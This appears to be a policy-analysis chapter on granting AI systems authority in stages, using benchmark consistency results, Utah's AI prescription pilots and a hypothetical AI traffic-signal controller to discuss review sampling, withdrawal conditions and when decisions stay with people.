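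### Humanity's First Exam

Recent tests of general-purpose AI models show how much information an average can leave out. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues published results for 18 models, each of which had answered every question six times.

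The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 answers in a family, four to each version. The same five models averaged 86 percent, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 percent.

The stricter score falls quickly because one wrong answer makes a whole set fail. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its single-try score is 83 percent. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and only five leave out the wrong one, so the chance that all four are right is one in three.

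Even so, 86 percent is much higher than the 61 percent we would expect if each of the 16 answers had an independent 3 percent chance of being wrong. The models answered most questions correctly every time and got a few wrong repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. A traffic controller with errors like these might run 99 junctions well and make the same mistake every day at the hundredth, and more testing at the 99 would not reveal it.

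Different models also made the same mistakes. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, although together they made few errors on the other three versions. An agency that has one model check another's timing plans should expect the second model to miss more errors than the two models' separate accuracy scores would suggest.

People may be better at catching some of these errors because they found different questions hard. Human volunteers did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, caused about 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. A person who looks at the camera picture may therefore add more protection than one who rechecks the arithmetic.

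On the original question in each family, individual volunteers were right 91 percent of the time, less often than the best models, so the results don't show that people are more reliable overall. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had failed, so the models would probably make fewer errors in ordinary use. The benchmark tests basic skills, not traffic control, so an agency would have to repeat the exercise with its own junctions. It could give the system four versions of the same traffic situation, with the street names changed or the lanes listed in a different order, and count how often all four answers are acceptable.

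### Utah's staged approval of AI prescriptions

An agency with little evidence can grant authority in stages and collect more evidence during each one. Utah is trying this in medicine with a pilot that began in October 2026. An AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians review the AI's work in three stages.

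| Patients | Physician's role | Authority mode | Upper limit on serious errors at the end, if none occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Act after approval | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Act and report | 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Act and report | Depends on the size of the sample |

The limits in the last column come from the 3/n rule, and they are loose. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of not appearing among the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for a few skin treatments, but 500 patients would be weak evidence for a drug with rare, dangerous side effects.

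Utah already had a broader pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Accounts of its first stage differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes checks on the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then on a random sample of about 10 percent. If 250 patients needed one drug each, they would provide little more than one case per drug, whereas 250 renewals in each class would support a separate estimate for each class. A road agency should likewise count its evidence separately for simple crossroads, junctions with trams and junctions beside schools.

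Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, considers the Doctronic pilot's safeguards meaningful, while *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the pilot "a flawed regulatory playbook". Granting authority in stages can't address every criticism, because a pilot's error count includes only the errors that reviewers notice.

A road agency could copy terms from the contract behind the acne pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla permission for 12 months. The company may offer only the services in its proposal, and all parties must agree in writing to any amendment. Its terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's outputs, so the company has a financial reason to be careful even after physicians stop checking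 every case.

### Stages for a traffic system

The approval rule can determine when an AI may introduce timing plans by itself. With the earlier figures, approval costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below $150 / (0.6 × $20,000), or 1.25 percent. Showing that the rate is this low takes 240 plans without a serious error, which is more than two years at two plans a week.

The agency could extend authority sooner to the safest part of the work. After 60 clean plans, it might let the AI reuse plans that an engineer has already approved, or shift up to five seconds from one phase to another as long as every pedestrian still has enough time to cross. New plans would still need approval.

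It isn't practical for a person to approve each green time, so the agency has to widen the controller's limits in stages instead. After a trial in shadow mode, the controller might start at five junctions in daylight, where it could change each green by up to five seconds from the fixed plan. Engineers could extend the range to ten seconds and then add nights, bad weather and more junctions. Each extension needs its own evidence, because a clean record in daylight is weak evidence of how well a camera works in the dark.

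Sampling still provides some evidence after full review ends, but engineers will be slow to detect a decline if the samples are small. Suppose an engineer checks 20 decisions a week and catches 60 percent of the errors among them. If the error rate rises to 5 percent, the engineer has a 46 percent chance of catching at least one error each week, so the first warning would take about two weeks on average.

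### Conditions for withdrawing authority

An agency should set the conditions for withdrawal before it grants authority, since staff who have come to depend on a system will be reluctant to give it up. It might use these:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Two serious errors in 40 timing plans | Engineers approve every plan again |
| The supplier changes the model or the agency changes the sensors | The count of clean decisions restarts |
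| A detector or camera fails | The junction runs its fixed plan until a technician repairs the fault |
| The controller commands conflicting greens, even if the monitor catches them | Engineers disconnect it everywhere until they find the cause |
| Nobody has read the logs for two weeks | The controller returns to its narrower limits |

A good system will sometimes meet the condition in the top row by chance. If its true error rate is 1.25 percent, it will make two or more errors in 40 plans about 9 percent of the time. This risk is worth accepting, because unnecessary approval costs the agency at most $150 a plan, while leaving a system with a 5 percent error rate unsupervised costs it a net $450.

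An agency should restart the count after a change of model even when the new model is more capable, because it may not be more reliable. In Humanity's First Exam, Google's flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right on all 16 answers 81 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon, although the margins of error overlap. A supplier may also replace a model without being asked. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their tests, Google retired one of the models they had used to select questions and redirected requests to its successor. An agency's contract should require notice of any such change.

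In some cases, the software can withdraw the AI system's authority automatically. Nobody needs to approve a return to a fixed timing plan that engineers have tested, and waiting for a meeting would prolong the fault. A person should decide whether to restore the authority.

### Small harms across a whole city

Critics could object that a rule applied to one decision at a time makes large harms look trivial. In the illustrative figures, bad choices of the next green cost an average of 2.5 cents per change. At 500 junctions with 3,840 changes a day each, this adds up to $48,000 a day, or about $17.5 million a year.

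The total cost of the errors justifies improving the controller but not having people approve each green, because approval would save $24,000 a day and cost about $213,000. People can do much more by looking for patterns in the errors. If engineers found a badly placed detector or a poor setting that caused a fifth of them, correcting it would save $9,600 a day, enough to pay for a large team.

The objection has more force when the same people bear the harm. Under the rule, ten minutes lost by one person counts the same as ten seconds lost by each of 60. If the 60 are different drivers every day, few will mind, but a resident who waits an extra ten minutes at the same crossing every week has a fair complaint. The agency can raise C for repeated or very long waits, or cap how long the controller can make anyone wait, even if a longer wait would save others more time.

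### Errors that no error rate includes

An error rate counts how often a controller departs from its objective, so it can't be used to tell whether the objective is wrong. A controller that minimised only vehicle delay, as Surtrac first did, could have an error rate (p) of zero by that measure while pedestrians waited longer. More decisions without a counted error would only increase the agency's confidence in it.

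The council's priorities affect both p and C. If it gives pedestrians' time more weight, some greens that looked correct become errors, and some existing errors become more serious. The council therefore has to settle the weights before anyone measures p. It should then add at least one measure that the controller does not optimise, such as the longest wait at each crossing or the number of complaints, because a problem with the objective is likely to appear there first.

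### Decisions that people should keep

A deeper objection is that people should keep some decisions no matter how reliable the machine is. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, made this argument on 30 October to a meeting of AI scientists and other experts at the Vatican. He said that certain decisions must never be delegated, and that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He gave the example of someone whose name goes on a list of suspects or into a border control database and who risks becoming a mere piece of data.

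His argument would hold even if the machine's error rate were one in a million, because a person who loses their freedom is owed reasons from someone who can be questioned, can change their mind and can take the blame. In the same speech he warned that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing a "faceless entity".

The main argument against human control is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose people decide one case in 100 wrongly, a machine decides one in 1,000 wrongly, and each error harms one person. Over 10,000 cases, human control would then harm 90 more people. Their interests count too, and it is little comfort to them that a human made the mistake. Defenders of human control can answer that the machine could advise the person who decides, which should prevent some of the 90 errors. But the evidence on reviewers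 suggests that people often combine a machine's advice with their own judgement badly, so this would not prevent all of them.

Much depends on what human control requires. The Italian text of the speech uses "controllo umano" (human control), while the English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* uses "human oversight". If a person had to make every decision that affects life, the conflict monitor would be unacceptable, because it switches a junction to flashing lights without a person's approval. But waiting for approval would let cars collide. The monitor is acceptable if human control instead means that people write the rule, test it, answer for it and can change it.

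The case for leaving a decision to people is therefore strongest when the decision involves judging a particular person and there is time to think. Controlling traffic signals rarely involves such decisions, but it could. Police might want a city's traffic system to recognise a suspect's number plate and hold the car at a red light until officers arrive. If the system identified the right car 999,999 times in a million and a wrong stop delayed the driver by only a few minutes, the approval rule could favour letting it act alone. A police officer should still make the decision to hold the car and answer for it, because the city would be using its signals to detain someone.
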